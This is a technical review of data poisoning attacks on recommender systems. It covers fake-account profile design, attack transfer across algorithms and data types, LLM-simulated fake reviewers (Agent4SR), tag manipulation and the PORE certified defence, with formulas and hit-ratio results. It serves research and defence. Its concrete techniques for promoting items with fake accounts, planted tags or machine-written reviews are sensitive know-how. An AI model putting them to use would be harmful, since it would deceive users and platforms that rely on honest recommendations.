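The attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, called UNAttack, targets user-based filtering on star ratings. This version uses a user's 30 nearest neighbours and skips the mean-centring. A fake account's 5 stars for the target count only if the account is among those 30. For each genuine user $u$, UNAttack tries to reduce

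$$\text{loss}_u=(1-\lambda)\sum_{v\in S_u}\sigma(s_{uv}-s_{uf})+\lambda\sum_{i\in L_u}\sigma(p_{ui}-p_{ut})$$

$s_{uv}$ is the similarity between users $u$ and $v$, $f$ is the fake account, $S_u$ is the set of the user's current neighbours and $L_u$ is her recommendation list. The predicted scores of a listed item and of the target are $p_{ui}$ and $p_{ut}$, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first sum shrinks as the fake account becomes more similar to the user than her neighbours are, and the second shrinks as the target's predicted score rises relative to those of the items on her list. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two sums.

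The researchers then trained two other recommenders, BPRMF and NCF, on data containing the same fake accounts. BPRMF is a form of matrix factorisation that learns by comparing items a user has used with items they haven't, and NCF is the neural network from *Neural Collaborative Filtering*. The table shows the top-20 hit ratio before and after an attack with 2% fake accounts.

| Data | Fake accounts | User-based filtering (UNAttack's own target) | BPRMF | NCF |
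|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 30 | 0.6% → 12.7% | 0.1% → 25.7% | 0.1% → 22.2% |
| Amazon video | 48 | 0.4% → 17.9% | 0.3% → 40.8% | 0.6% → 32.6% |
| MovieLens | 19 | 0.6% → 9.1% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% |

On FilmTrust and Amazon, the fake profiles worked better on other algorithms than on the one UNAttack targets. On MovieLens, they lost about four fifths of their effect on the other algorithms. Data density probably explains much of this difference. The average item has about 59 ratings on MovieLens, 17 on FilmTrust and 9 on Amazon. On Amazon, 48 fake ratings therefore make the target one of the most rated items in the catalogue, which will affect many algorithms.

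The choice of filler items also mattered, so popularity can't be the whole explanation. A random attack with the same 48 accounts reached only 6.5% on NCF, a fifth of UNAttack's result. On BPRMF the random attack's hit ratio was 1.7% at an attack size of 0.5%, 8.7% at 1% and 1.3% at 2%, which suggests a misprint or unstable training. The researchers averaged over ten target items and gave no error margins, so small differences mean little.

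*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* reports larger effects, but only on the kind of system the attack targets, which uses matrix factorisation of star ratings. With fake accounts equal to 1% of genuine users, the top-10 hit ratio rose from 0.17% to 25.7% on Amazon music ratings and from 0.15% to 44.2% on Yelp. With 5%, it reached 60.2% on Amazon music and 68.1% on Yelp.

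The attack optimises each fake profile for the 400 genuine users whose removal would change the target's predicted ratings most. Selecting users this way added little. In the 1% attack on the music data, optimising for all users gave 24.9%, and optimising for 400 random users gave 20.5%.

The researchers never tested these profiles on a different algorithm. They did test an attacker who had only part of the ratings and didn't know how long the system's hidden vectors were. A wrong guess about the length made little difference, but the attacker still knew the system used matrix factorisation.

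Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked NeuMF, a version of NCF that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They train a surrogate further until it recommends the target widely but still predicts genuine behaviour well, and call the result a poison model. They then use the items this model would recommend to the fake account as its fillers. They reason that a recommender's predictions resemble its training data, so the predictions of a successfully poisoned model should resemble the poison data. Each time the method uses an item as filler, it lowers that item's chance of being chosen again, which ties the target to a wider range of items.

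The transfer test changed only the number of layers in the neural network. The attacker still had all the training data and knew the algorithm. The table shows top-10 hit ratios for an attack with 5% fake accounts. The Last.fm data records which users tagged which musicians.

| Data | Target items | Network known to the attacker | Different number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (943 users) | Random | 0.25% → 1.51% | 0.23% → 1.50% |
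| MovieLens (943 users) | Unpopular | 0% → 2.06% | 0% → 1.41% |
| Last.fm (701 users) | Random | 0.24% → 2.43% | 0.09% → 2.14% |
| Last.fm (701 users) | Unpopular | 0.03% → 1.61% | 0.01% → 1.84% |

The profiles kept most of their effect, and they became more effective for unpopular musicians. Smaller attacks were less reliable. With 1% fake accounts and random Last.fm targets, the transferred profiles reached 0.22%, slightly less than the random attack's 0.24%.

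All of these effects involve small numbers of people. On MovieLens, a 5% attack uses 47 fake accounts, and a rise from 0.25% to 1.51% is about 12 more users. On a larger MovieLens set with 6,040 users, 302 fake accounts brought the target to about 50 more users. The attack used several fake accounts for each additional user it reached. Huang and colleagues emphasise that unpopular musicians reached 52.6 times more users in their Last.fm test, but the increase was from a fraction of one user to about 11.

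These figures are close to UNAttack's 2.5% on NCF, which was also measured on MovieLens, with longer lists but fewer accounts. On that dataset, neither method got a neural recommender to recommend a target to many people.

### From clicks to ratings and back

Transfer that requires converting one data type to another is harder to test, because someone has to decide how many stars a click is worth or which ratings count as a click. Huang and colleagues trained their recommender only on ones and zeros. They write that the attack also applies to systems with explicit ratings, since those systems can rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 before training, but they didn't test this.

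The claim depends on how the system treats items that a user hasn't rated. Suppose a model predicts a value $\hat y$ between 0 and 1 and trains on binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for ones and zeros. A record with value $y$ then changes the model's raw score in proportion to $y-\hat y$. A click has $y=1$, so it always pushes the score up. If the system divides star ratings by five, a 3-star filler rating has $y=0.6$ and pushes the score down where the model already predicts 0.7.

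Huang's method draws each filler's score from around that item's average, so on a rating system about as many fillers would score below average as above it. The fake account's vector would then carry little information about its taste, and the attack would rely mainly on the 5 stars for the target. A system that treats unrated items as zeros would still count a score of 0.6 as a sign of interest. The claim is therefore plausible for that kind of system but doubtful for one that fits only known ratings.

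In their comparisons, Huang and colleagues ran older rating attacks against a recommender that ignores star values. In the MovieLens experiments, the site collects star ratings but trains only on which users rated which movies. Fake accounts in the random and bandwagon attacks submit realistic star ratings, which the system converts to 1s, so the attacker needs the star values only to avoid detection.

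They also tried PGA, an optimised attack that Li and colleagues designed in 2016 for matrix factorisation of ratings. They apparently ran it directly on the implicit feedback, a table of ones and zeros, without first generating rating profiles and converting them. With 5% fake accounts and random targets, PGA reached 0.90% on MovieLens, compared with 0.78% for the random attack. On Last.fm it reached 2.10%, slightly less than the random attack's 2.16%.

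The same method, PGA, looks much stronger against rating-based matrix factorisation, the setting it was designed for. With 5% fake accounts, it reached 57% on Amazon music and 64% on Yelp. The change from star ratings to binary data doesn't explain the whole difference. The Amazon music data has fewer than six ratings per item, and 5% of its users is 442 accounts, so almost any attack there would swamp the genuine ratings.

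The UNAttack experiment may be a better test of conversion, though the researchers presented it as a test of algorithm transfer. The fake profiles contained star ratings, but BPRMF and NCF were both built for implicit feedback, and the researchers don't say how the ratings entered those models. The results suggest that the software discarded them. Without scores, the random and average attacks are identical, so the models should respond to both in nearly the same way.

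| Amazon video, hit ratio after the attack | Random attack | Average attack |
|---|---|---|
| User-based filtering, 0.5% fake accounts | 0.97% | 1.31% |
| User-based filtering, 1% fake accounts | 1.84% | 2.30% |
| BPRMF, 0.5% fake accounts | 1.74% | 1.76% |
| BPRMF, 1% fake accounts | 8.74% | 8.75% |

The average attack had a clear advantage on the star-rating system and almost none on BPRMF. If this reading is right, profiles designed for ratings still worked after being converted into ones and zeros, and they became more effective on two of the three datasets.

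The design of these attacks makes that result less surprising. UNAttack, the influence-function attack and Huang's attack all calculate a value for every candidate filler, but only to rank the candidates. They then pick the top items and draw new scores for them from ordinary distributions. The optimised part of the profile is its list of items, which binarisation keeps.

The argument is weaker for moving an attack from click data to a rating-based system, because some rating-based systems need scores and a list of clicked items has none.

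Detectors that rely on star ratings don't work on data without them. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on five features of each account's ratings, such as how far its scores fall from the items' averages. On MovieLens it missed between 23% and 38% of their fake accounts and wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine users. Removing the flagged accounts cut the hit ratio of a 5% attack from 1.51% to 0.67%, and in a 1% attack all four methods ended at 0.29%. In the Last.fm data, every recorded value is 1, so no account deviates from an item's average and all the features are 0.

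### Old attacks rebuilt for other data

In an example of strategy transfer, *Robustness Analysis of Naïve Bayesian Classifier-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Kaleli and Polat, 2013) adapts six rating attacks to a system where users can only like or dislike an item. It converts MovieLens ratings of 4 and 5 stars to 1 and lower ratings to 0, and leaves unrated items empty. A 0 is therefore a real dislike, so the data is simplified explicit feedback, and an attacker can still demote an item by disliking it.

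Several attacks needed a new way to choose filler scores. A random attack, for instance, can't rate fillers near the system's average, because a user can't submit a score such as 0.6. Giving every filler a 1 would be easy to detect. Kaleli and Polat's versions work as follows.

| Attack | Filler items | Other chosen items | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Like or dislike at random | None | Like to promote, dislike to demote |
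| Average | The majority's verdict on each item | None | Like to promote, dislike to demote |
| Bandwagon | Like or dislike at random | Like the 10 most popular items | Like to promote, dislike to demote |
| Segment | Like or dislike at random | Like 5 items popular with the intended audience | Like |
| Reverse bandwagon | Like or dislike at random | Dislike the 10 least popular items | Dislike |
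| Love/hate | Like everything | None | Dislike |

The recommender they attacked treats each other user's verdict on an item as a clue to what Alice will think of it. It calculates

$$P(\text{class}\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)\ \propto\ P(\text{class})\prod_{u}P(f_u\mid\text{class})$$

for the two classes "like" and "dislike", where $f_u$ is user $u$'s verdict on the item, and predicts the more probable class. It estimates how informative each user is from the items that Alice has already judged. The method is "naïve" because it treats all the users' verdicts as independent clues.

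An invented example shows why copying the majority is effective here. Suppose that most people like 80% of the films Alice likes and 40% of the films she dislikes. An average-attack account copies the majority, so the classifier learns that a "like" from this account is twice as common when Alice likes a film as when she doesn't. If the account likes the target film, the odds that Alice will like it double. Ten such accounts multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, because the classifier treats them as independent even though they all copy the same source. A random-attack account likes a random half of the films, so on average it doesn't change the odds.

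The results fit this explanation. Kaleli and Polat used fake accounts equal to 15% of the users, each rating 15% of the films. The average attack raised the share of users predicted to like a promoted film by 56.75 percentage points, and the bandwagon attack raised it by 39. The random and segment attacks did much less, and at some sizes the random attack failed. The average attack also worked best for demoting a film.

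The attack was very large, with about 141 accounts each adding 252 filler ratings. That put more than 35,000 fake ratings alongside 100,000 genuine ones, so about a quarter of the data was fake. Effects grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so cutting the attack's size would reduce its effect by a smaller proportion. The segment attack may also have looked weak because Kaleli and Polat averaged its effect over all users, although it targets only some of them.

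They introduced a new measure, the ratio shift, which is the percentage of "like" predictions for the target after the attack minus the percentage before. They needed it because the standard measure, prediction shift, tracks changes in numerical ratings, such as from 3.2 to 3.9 stars, and so doesn't work for a system that outputs "like" or "dislike". An attack may also bring a user very close to "like" without changing the output.

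If "like" is 1 and "dislike" is 0, the ratio shift equals the average change in the prediction over all users, because both are the change in the share of ones. Neither measure tracks whether the film appears near the top of anyone's list, so the 56.75 points can't be compared with the hit ratios of the other attacks. Kaleli and Polat also didn't run the original star-rating attacks on the same data, so their experiment shows that the ideas work on likes and dislikes but not how much weaker they become.

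The UNAttack study moved an attack in the opposite direction, from views to star ratings. Yang, Gong and Cai designed the original attack in 2017 for systems that use co-visitation, which counts two items as related when the same people view both. For comparison, the UNAttack study adapted it to rating profiles. Each fake account gave the target item the top score and also rated items that genuine users often rate together with it, using scores drawn around each item's average.

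On user-based filtering with 2% fake accounts, these profiles raised the hit ratio to 3.1% on FilmTrust, 4.7% on MovieLens and 10.4% on Amazon. The random attack reached 1.1%, 0.6% and 4.3%, and UNAttack did better than both on all three datasets. An idea developed for viewing data therefore worked on a recommender that uses star ratings, though the researchers wrote new ratings for it rather than converting fake views. Their default system also compared users with the plain cosine, which counts shared items toward similarity even when the scores carry no information. The attacks did about as well when the system used Pearson correlation, and much worse when it measured the distance between users' ratings. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make fake users match the direction of a real user's ratings than to bring them close to those ratings.

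*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* rebuilt its method for a recommender that treats users and items as points in a network. An imaginary walker moves between users and the items they have rated, returning now and then to Alice, and the system recommends the unrated items where the walker spends most time. The chance of moving from user $u$ to item $i$ is

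$$q_{ui}=\frac{r_{ui}}{\sum_j r_{uj}}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the star rating. The researchers took an existing attack on this kind of system and optimised it only for the 400 most influential users. The new version beat the old one in eight of ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. With 1% fake accounts it reached 21.3% on the Amazon music data, compared with 20.7% for the old version.

This small improvement matters less for transfer than the formula, which treats a 1-star rating as a weak link to an item and a 5-star rating as a strong one. Stars therefore behave like play counts, and no rating works directly against an item. If an attacker converted every click into the same rating, that constant would cancel out of $q_{ui}$, leaving a fake user's links to its items exactly as strong as in the click data. A rating-based system of this kind should be among the easiest to attack with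 converted clicks, but the researchers didn't test this.

### The missing experiment with tags and ratings

None of these studies designs fake profiles on tag data and tests them on a recommender that learns from ratings, or the reverse. The Last.fm experiment comes closest, because its data began as 186,479 tag assignments by 1,892 users. Huang and colleagues removed the tag words, kept one record for each user-musician pair, and dropped users and musicians with fewer than ten records. They then designed and tested the attack on the same records. Their fake accounts don't choose any tags, and the experiment uses no ratings.

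A direct test would need data in which the same people rate and tag the same items, as on MovieLens.

1. Train a tag-based recommender on the tags alone, and several rating-based recommenders on the ratings alone. These should include user-based filtering with Pearson correlation, item-based filtering, and matrix factorisation with item biases, because these algorithms are likely to treat converted profiles differently.
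2. Design overload and piggyback attacks using only the tag data, with a fixed number of accounts and of tag assignments per account. Pick both popular and obscure targets.
3. Check that each attack works on the tag-based recommender. If it fails there, a failure on ratings would show nothing about transfer.
4. Convert each pair of fake account and item into a rating by a rule chosen in advance. One version could give every item 5 stars, another 3 stars, and a third could give each filler its average rating and the target 5 stars.
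5. Add the converted profiles to the rating data, retrain, and measure both prediction shift and hit ratio. Huang and colleagues averaged 30 training runs for each result because neural recommenders vary from run to run, and a test that looks for small effects should do the same.
6. Repeat the test with the same number of accounts that do nothing except give the target 5 stars, and with an ordinary average attack that uses as many ratings.

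The accounts in the last step that rate only the target are the most important comparison. Any conversion that gives the target 5 stars also raises its average rating, which may improve its position even if the tag attack contributed nothing. If converted piggyback profiles do no better than these accounts, the design of the tag attack hasn't transferred. Comparing the converted profiles with the average attack shows how much an attacker loses by working from tags when the site accepts ratings directly.

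The reverse experiment would start from rating attacks, so researchers would have to supply the tags. A converter could give each item its own most common tag, or give every item in a profile the same made-up tag. The made-up tag would make a bandwagon attack very similar to tag overlap, because the target and the best-sellers would share a tag. The common tags would leave the target's description largely unchanged, and might do nothing for an obscure item with only a few tags. Researchers would have to report both versions, because the choice of tags could determine the result.

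### A guarantee against any fake profile

Unlike the experiments so far, which test particular attacks, *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on what any set of fake profiles can do, up to a certain number of accounts. The limit holds whichever algorithm the site uses. It applies to binary, star and continuous scores, even if each fake account rates the entire catalogue. It therefore also covers tag or click attacks that have been converted into rows in a table of users and items.

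PORE builds many small recommenders instead of one large one. Each learns from the records of $s$ randomly chosen users and recommends items only to those users. PORE then gives each user the $N$ items that the most small recommenders chose for that user. If there are few fake accounts, many of the samples contain none, and the attacker can't influence the recommenders trained on those samples.

With $n$ genuine users and $e$ fake accounts, the probability that a sample contains no fake account is

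$$q_e=\prod_{j=1}^{e}\frac{n+j-s}{n+j}$$

On the smaller MovieLens set, with 943 users and samples of 200, the chance that a sample contains no fake account is 79% with one fake account, 30% with five and 9% with ten. Jia and colleagues use the same counting argument to bound how far the votes for each item can move. A recommended item keeps its place if its lead is too large for the attacker to overcome. From this they calculate a number $r$ for every user, the certified intersection size, and guarantee that at least $r$ items from a chosen set remain among the user's $N$ recommendations. The set can be the user's original list or the items the user is known to like. If $r$ is 3 for a list of ten and the set contains items the user likes, at least 30% of the list will be items the user likes, whatever the fake accounts do.

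Counting every possible sample would take far too long, so PORE estimates the vote shares from 100,000 random samples. The chance that $r$ is too high for even one user is at most 0.1%.

The guarantee tolerates few fake accounts. With the default settings, the theorem's condition implies that $r$ can be above zero for a list of ten only while at least about one sample in eleven is free of fake accounts. On the smaller MovieLens set, that allows at most ten fake accounts, about 1% of the genuine users. On the larger one, with 6,040 users and samples of 500, it allows at most 27, or less than 0.5%. These are upper limits for a user whose samples all vote for the same item, and most users would lose their guarantee with fewer fake accounts. The guarantee would not cover the MovieLens attacks described above, which used 2% and 5% fake accounts.

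Smaller samples tolerate more fake accounts but give each recommender less to learn from. The loss in accuracy can be small. On the smaller MovieLens set, 33.3% of the items in PORE's lists were ones users had rated in the held-out data, compared with 33.1% for a single item-based recommender trained on everything. On the larger set the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. With BPR, the ranking method that BPRMF uses, PORE did better than the single recommender on both sets. These comparisons used samples of 300 and 1,000 users, which are larger than the default. At 300, the ceiling on fake accounts for the smaller set falls from ten to six, although Jia and colleagues found that sample size made little difference to accuracy.

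The guarantee is also poorly suited to the attacks sellers are most likely to attempt. It covers untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse overall, and Jia and colleagues leave the promotion of a chosen item to future work. Suppose PORE guarantees nine of Alice's ten items. An attacker can still put his product in the tenth place, and do the same for every other user, without breaking the guarantee. Protection against promotion would instead need a limit on the number of genuine users who could see the target item.

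The calculation also assumes that the starting table contains no fake accounts. A site that has been open to the public for years can't be sure of that, and if some of its existing users are fake, the $r$ it calculates describes recommendations that an attacker may already have changed.

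## Recommenders that combine ratings with tags, clicks or text

Some recommenders learn from both ratings and other data, such as clicks, tags or reviews. In these systems, a false click, tag or review can change a predicted rating without first being converted into a rating. This is cross-signal transfer. The best evidence for it comes from experiments with fake reviews. The effects described below for clicks and tags are deduced from published formulas, and no experiment with fake accounts has confirmed them.

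### Browsing that shifts a predicted rating

Besides the usual user vectors $x_u$ and item vectors $y_i$, the SVD++ model that Koren and Bell describe gives each item $j$ a second vector, $z_j$, which becomes part of the description of everyone who has rated that item:

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\mu+b_u+b_i+y_i\cdot\Big(x_u+\frac{1}{\sqrt{|R(u)|}}\sum_{j\in R(u)}z_j\Big)$$

$R(u)$ is the set of items that user $u$ has rated, and $|R(u)|$ is the number of items in it. The sum does not use the rating values, but it still lowered the root mean squared error on the Netflix data from 0.9025 to 0.8924 stars, with vectors of 100 numbers.

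Suppose that a fake account $f$ gives the target $t$ 5 stars, and let $e$ be the gap between 5 and the model's current prediction. Leaving aside the penalty on large vectors, one training step with step size $\gamma$ changes the target's vector to

$$y_t+\gamma e\Big(x_f+\frac{1}{\sqrt{|R(f)|}}\sum_{j\in R(f)}z_j\Big)$$

In ordinary matrix factorisation the bracket contains only $x_f$, which the fake account's filler scores must shape first. In SVD++ the second term gives the account a taste based only on which items it has rated. Genuine horror fans shape the $z_j$ of horror films, so a fake account that has rated twenty of those films pulls the target towards horror fans even if its scores are uninformative.

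The same step adds $\gamma e\,y_t/\sqrt{|R(f)|}$ to the $z_j$ of every item in the fake account's set. For a genuine user who shares $c$ of those items, this raises the predicted rating of the target by

$$\gamma e\,\|y_t\|^2\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{|R(f)|\,|R(u)|}}$$

The fraction is the cosine between the two users' rows in a table of ones and zeros, so the rating predictor contains a measure used in click-based filtering. For a new target, $y_t$ is close to zero, and this second effect is small until training moves $y_t$ away from zero.

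If the fillers' vectors all point the same way, their scaled sum grows with the square root of their number, so an attacker needs four times as many fillers to double an account's influence. SVD++ may also weaken the segment attack, as binarisation can, because the sum includes the items rated low along with the favourites.

### Cheap views and costly purchases

In the attacks described so far, the fake account has to rate its filler items. Koren and Bell also give a version of the model with a separate sum for each kind of behaviour, such as one for films the user rented and one for films she browsed. They could not test this version. In it, an attacker can fill the browsing set by opening pages and needs to rate only the target.

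Genuine users who browse a lot but rate little would be the most exposed. Because they have few ratings, their own vectors $x_u$ stay near zero, and the model represents them almost entirely by the items they have looked at.

Shops face a similar problem if they use a multi-behaviour recommender, which predicts purchases partly from free actions such as viewing a product or adding it to the basket. If the formula above predicted purchases instead of ratings, a fake account could view 100 products that a particular audience likes and buy only the target. A seller promoting his own product would get most of the purchase price back. If the viewed products' vectors point the same way, the account has ten times the pull of one that viewed a single product, at no extra cost.

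Accounts that only view items would not affect a model trained only on purchases. They would affect a model that also learned to predict views and used the same item vectors for both tasks. Koren and Bell point out that a model learns during training how much weight to give each kind of behaviour, which offers some protection. If fake views became so common that views no longer predicted purchases, the model would give views less weight. An attack too small to change the overall relationship between views and purchases would not reduce that weight.

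None of the attacks in the preceding sections poisons views or baskets and then measures the effect on predicted purchases, though a wider search might find one that does. The Steam data that Mao and colleagues used for their trigger-item attack comes closest in content, but it merges several kinds of behaviour into one table. A test would have to keep the behaviours separate, add fake views with and without a purchase of the target item, and count how often that item appears in lists of predicted purchases.

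### Tags as extra users and items

Tso-Sutter, Marinho and Schmidt-Thieme (2008), in *Tag-aware Recommender Systems by Fusion of Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, added tags to ordinary collaborative filtering. In the user-based half of their system, they treat each tag as an extra item that a user has "used" if she has ever attached it. In the item-based half, they treat each tag as an extra user who has "used" every item that carries it. They then combine the two predictions in a weighted sum, in which $\lambda$ sets the balance.

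The small folksonomy from Pitsilis and colleagues shows what this does to a tag attack. Clark has used Resource #3 and the tags "dog" and "car". One of the fake accounts in the overload attack has used the bogus item and the same two tags. Without tags the two have nothing in common, which is why the attack failed on a shop-style recommender. With tags as extra items, their cosine is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt3}=0.667$$

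Bob and David have each used two items that Clark hasn't, so their cosine with him would be at most $2/\sqrt{3\cdot4}=0.577$ even if they had used exactly his two tags. Alice's cosine with him is lower. The fake account is Clark's nearest neighbour, and a system that uses only the nearest neighbour recommends the bogus item to him.

The item-based half of the recommender resists the attack better. The bogus item's cosine similarity with Resource #3 rises from 0 to 0.365, the same as Resource #2's, but Resource #1's is 0.722. The item recommended to Clark therefore depends on $\lambda$.

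An attacker can also use the item-based half to make an item appear to have more users, and this takes few accounts. If the table holds only ones and zeros, each different word on the target counts as one more user no matter how many accounts attached it, so a single account can add twenty users by attaching twenty words. The intended neighbours must also carry these words, because other words only lengthen the target's column and lower its cosines.

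Tso-Sutter and colleagues tested their method, without any attack, on 2,917 users, 1,853 artists and 2,045 tags from Last.fm. Fusing the two halves of the method with tags gave the best recall, but adding tags to either half on its own did not help. A blog post about the paper (2017) calls this weak evidence for real systems, because the test hid only one artist per user and checked whether it appeared in a list of ten. The system predicted which artists people had listened to, and it would need a rule for giving tags a star value before it could predict ratings.

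### Predicting stars from tags

Other systems do predict star ratings from tags. *Tagommenders* (2009) infers how much each user likes a tag and uses that to predict her ratings of films. Gedikli and Jannach, in *Rating items by rating tags*, describe the calculation. The inferred rating of tag $t$ by user $u$ is

$$\hat r_{u,t}=\frac{\sum_m w(m,t)\,r_{u,m}}{\sum_m w(m,t)}$$

where the sum runs over the films with that tag that she has rated, and $w(m,t)$ is the tag's share of all the tag assignments on film $m$. If her action films got 5 stars, "action" gets about 5 stars.

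An attacker could exploit this with a made-up word. Suppose a fake account attaches "velvetine" to one well-loved film, and no other film has that tag. The share $w$, however small, is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so everyone who gave that film 5 stars now has an inferred rating of 5 for "velvetine". The attacker then attaches the word to the target. This is the tag overlap attack again, and up to this point it requires no ratings. Gedikli and Jannach removed tags that fewer than two users had applied. With that filter, the attacker would need two accounts.

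The next step in their calculation makes the attack harder. This step starts with the user's average rating and adds a weighted average of the differences between her rating of each of the film's tags and her mean rating of those tags. If the weights are equal, these differences cancel and the false tag has no effect. The weights come from the people who have rated the film, and a tag gets more weight if those who like the tag also liked the film. A false "action" tag on a romance should therefore get little weight once enough genuine users have rated the film. A film that nobody has rated has no weights, so the attacker would have to create them with fake ratings, in addition to adding false tags.

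The incentive to run such a system also looks modest. On MovieLens data, the best version Gedikli and Jannach tried had a root mean squared error of 1.1355, compared with 1.1363 for an item-based method without tags, although it was somewhat better at separating films people liked from films they didn't.

### Fake reviews and simulated users

Review text is the only non-rating signal that an experiment has shown to affect predicted ratings. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to simulate each fake user. Their method, Agent4SR, needs no access to the site's rating table.

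1. The language model reads the target's title and category and invents a person who would like it, with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits.
2. A second prompt asks whether this person would really want the target. If the answer is no, the program invents someone else. It then picks a varied set of people from the candidates.
3. Each simulated user gives the target the top rating and a good review.
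4. The site shows the simulated user batches of other items. The language model chooses some that suit the person and rates them, with the person's recent and most relevant past ratings in the prompt.
5. It reviews these fillers in words that also fit the target. If the target is a large gaming monitor, the review of a games controller praises a "peripheral device" that is "deeply immersive".

The last step resembles tag overlap because the filler and the target end up with the same vocabulary. A recommender that uses review text may treat them as similar.

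Gu and colleagues tested this on Amazon ratings and reviews of books, car products and pet supplies, adding fake users equal to 5% of the genuine ones. They attacked two systems that used only ratings and two "dual-tower" systems that combined ratings with review text. The table compares the top-10 hit ratios of the simulated users and the best older attack in each case.

| Attacked system | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
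|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only, matrix factorisation | 18.9% / 18.9% | 3.2% / 6.2% | 11.6% / 9.3% |
| Ratings only, neural | 4.4% / 5.5% | 1.4% / 2.3% | 15.8% / 18.9% |
| Ratings and reviews, early combination | 0.74% / 1.12% | 0.28% / 0.32% | 2.32% / 2.69% |
| Ratings and reviews, late combination | 0.57% / 0.63% | 0.33% / 0.31% | 2.05% / 2.10% |

The simulated users did best in ten of the twelve cases, though some margins are tiny. In the bottom right cell, the difference is less than half a user out of 880. The older segment attack was also at a disadvantage, because Gu and colleagues lacked the data to pick a real audience and used best-sellers as the audience's favourites. It still nearly matched the simulated users on books.

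Their comparison of the older attacks is more informative about cross-signal transfer. They ran each of six rating attacks twice on the two systems that read reviews, once with random vectors in place of the fake accounts' reviews and once with reviews that a language model wrote to go with the fake ratings. Only the text should differ between the runs. The target's predicted rating was higher with the written reviews in all 36 comparisons, typically by about 0.01 stars and at most by 0.07. The results have no error margins, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference.

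Planting the target's features in other reviews produced larger gains, at least on one system. With early combination on the book data, the hit ratio was 0.72% with random vectors in place of reviews, 0.78% with ordinary written reviews and 1.12% with planted features. Among 3,441 users, planted features reached about 14 more people than random vectors did. With late combination, the difference was about two people. No run used fake reviews without fake ratings, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of text alone.

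Agent4SR's accounts were also the hardest for two published detectors to find, but those detectors examine ratings and ignore the text. Gu and colleagues did not study how to detect machine-written reviews. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) studies agents that attack as a group.

### Changing the catalogue's own text

Nazary's Poison-RAG attack edits films' tags. The recommender it targets turns each film's title, genres, tags and description into a vector and finds the films closest to the user's vector. A language model then reorders those films. In one version, the user's vector is the average of the vectors of films she has rated, weighted by her ratings, so it combines ratings with text.

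A changed tag can therefore affect the list in two ways. It moves the film's vector and, if Alice has rated that film, her profile too. The second effect is weak because, with the dataset's 46 ratings per user and an average of, say, 3.5 stars, a film that Alice gave 5 stars makes up about 3% of her profile.

To choose a tag for film $i$, the attack scores each candidate tag $t$ by

$$\log\frac{P(t\mid\text{opposite class})}{P(t\mid\text{own class})}\times\cos(t,i)$$

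The classes are popular and "long-tail" (rarely chosen) films. For a popular film, the first factor favours words that are common on long-tail films and rare on popular ones. The second favours words that suit the film. The "local" version takes candidate words from similar films, and the "global" version uses one pool of words for the whole catalogue.

The data had only 365 users and 3,079 films, and about 70% of the films had no tags. In a second version of the data, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each film, and software extracted tags from the descriptions. The table shows the local attack with one altered tag per film, before the language model reorders the list. Each figure is the share of test cases in which the system recommended a film the user had chosen, with profiles weighted by how recent the ratings were.

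| Films | Original data | With generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 32.3% → 30.2% | 37.5% → 19.8% |
| Long-tail | 9.1% → 4.6% | 9.1% → 4.6% |

The attack pushed popular films down but failed to lift obscure ones. Long-tail hits, which it was meant to raise, fell by half, and a smaller share of the long tail appeared in recommendations. The global attack was meant to make popular films less prominent but made them more so. Pushing popular films down may have been easier because they already appear on many lists, while an obscure film has to overtake thousands of others.

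These percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 192 for popular films and 66 for long-tail ones. For popular films, hits fall from 62 to 58 on the original data, which could easily be chance. With generated text, they fall from 72 to 38, which is much harder to explain by chance.

That second fall also counts against the paper's view that generated text is a partial defence. The paper's discussion attributes the small drop to the data with generated text, but its results table lists that drop under the original data. Generated text did help films of middling popularity, which the attack didn't target. The damage to popular films was far greater with generated text, perhaps because the system had more tags to rely on.

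The objective covers every popular and long-tail film at once, so the attacker would need editing rights over much more than one seller's products. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise concludes that careful changes to item text can alter recommendations, and calls for checks on where the text comes from.

### Public facts as a guide to fake ratings

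An attacker can also use genuine non-rating data. *SAShA* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2020) used DBpedia, a public database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, to choose filler items for attacks with star ratings. It compared each item in the catalogue with the target by categories, formal class or other facts, such as who made it, and each fake account drew its fillers from the most similar quarter. The recommender itself had none of this information.

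They tested the method on 76,421 book ratings from LibraryThing and 64,079 film ratings from Yahoo, with 50 random targets. The table shows top-10 hit ratios when the number of fake accounts is 1% of the number of genuine users. The second column of figures gives the results with the class information.

| Data and system | Random attack | Random, similar fillers | Average attack | Love/hate attack |
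|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, user-based | 7.4% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 50.2% |
| Books, item-based | 28.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% | 87.4% |
| Books, matrix factorisation | 76.7% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 95.5% |
| Films, user-based | 18.9% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 60.4% |
| Films, item-based | 32.9% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 88.8% |
| Films, matrix factorisation | 41.0% | 44.6% | 48.9% | 95.6% |

Similar fillers raised the random attack's hit ratio in all 18 comparisons across three attack sizes, by 0.2% to 15% in relative terms. With category information from one step further into the database, the random attack on film data did about as well as the average attack, so public facts made up for not knowing each film's average rating. On the book data, the same kind of information made the random attack on user-based filtering slightly worse, so an attacker wouldn't know in advance which facts to use.

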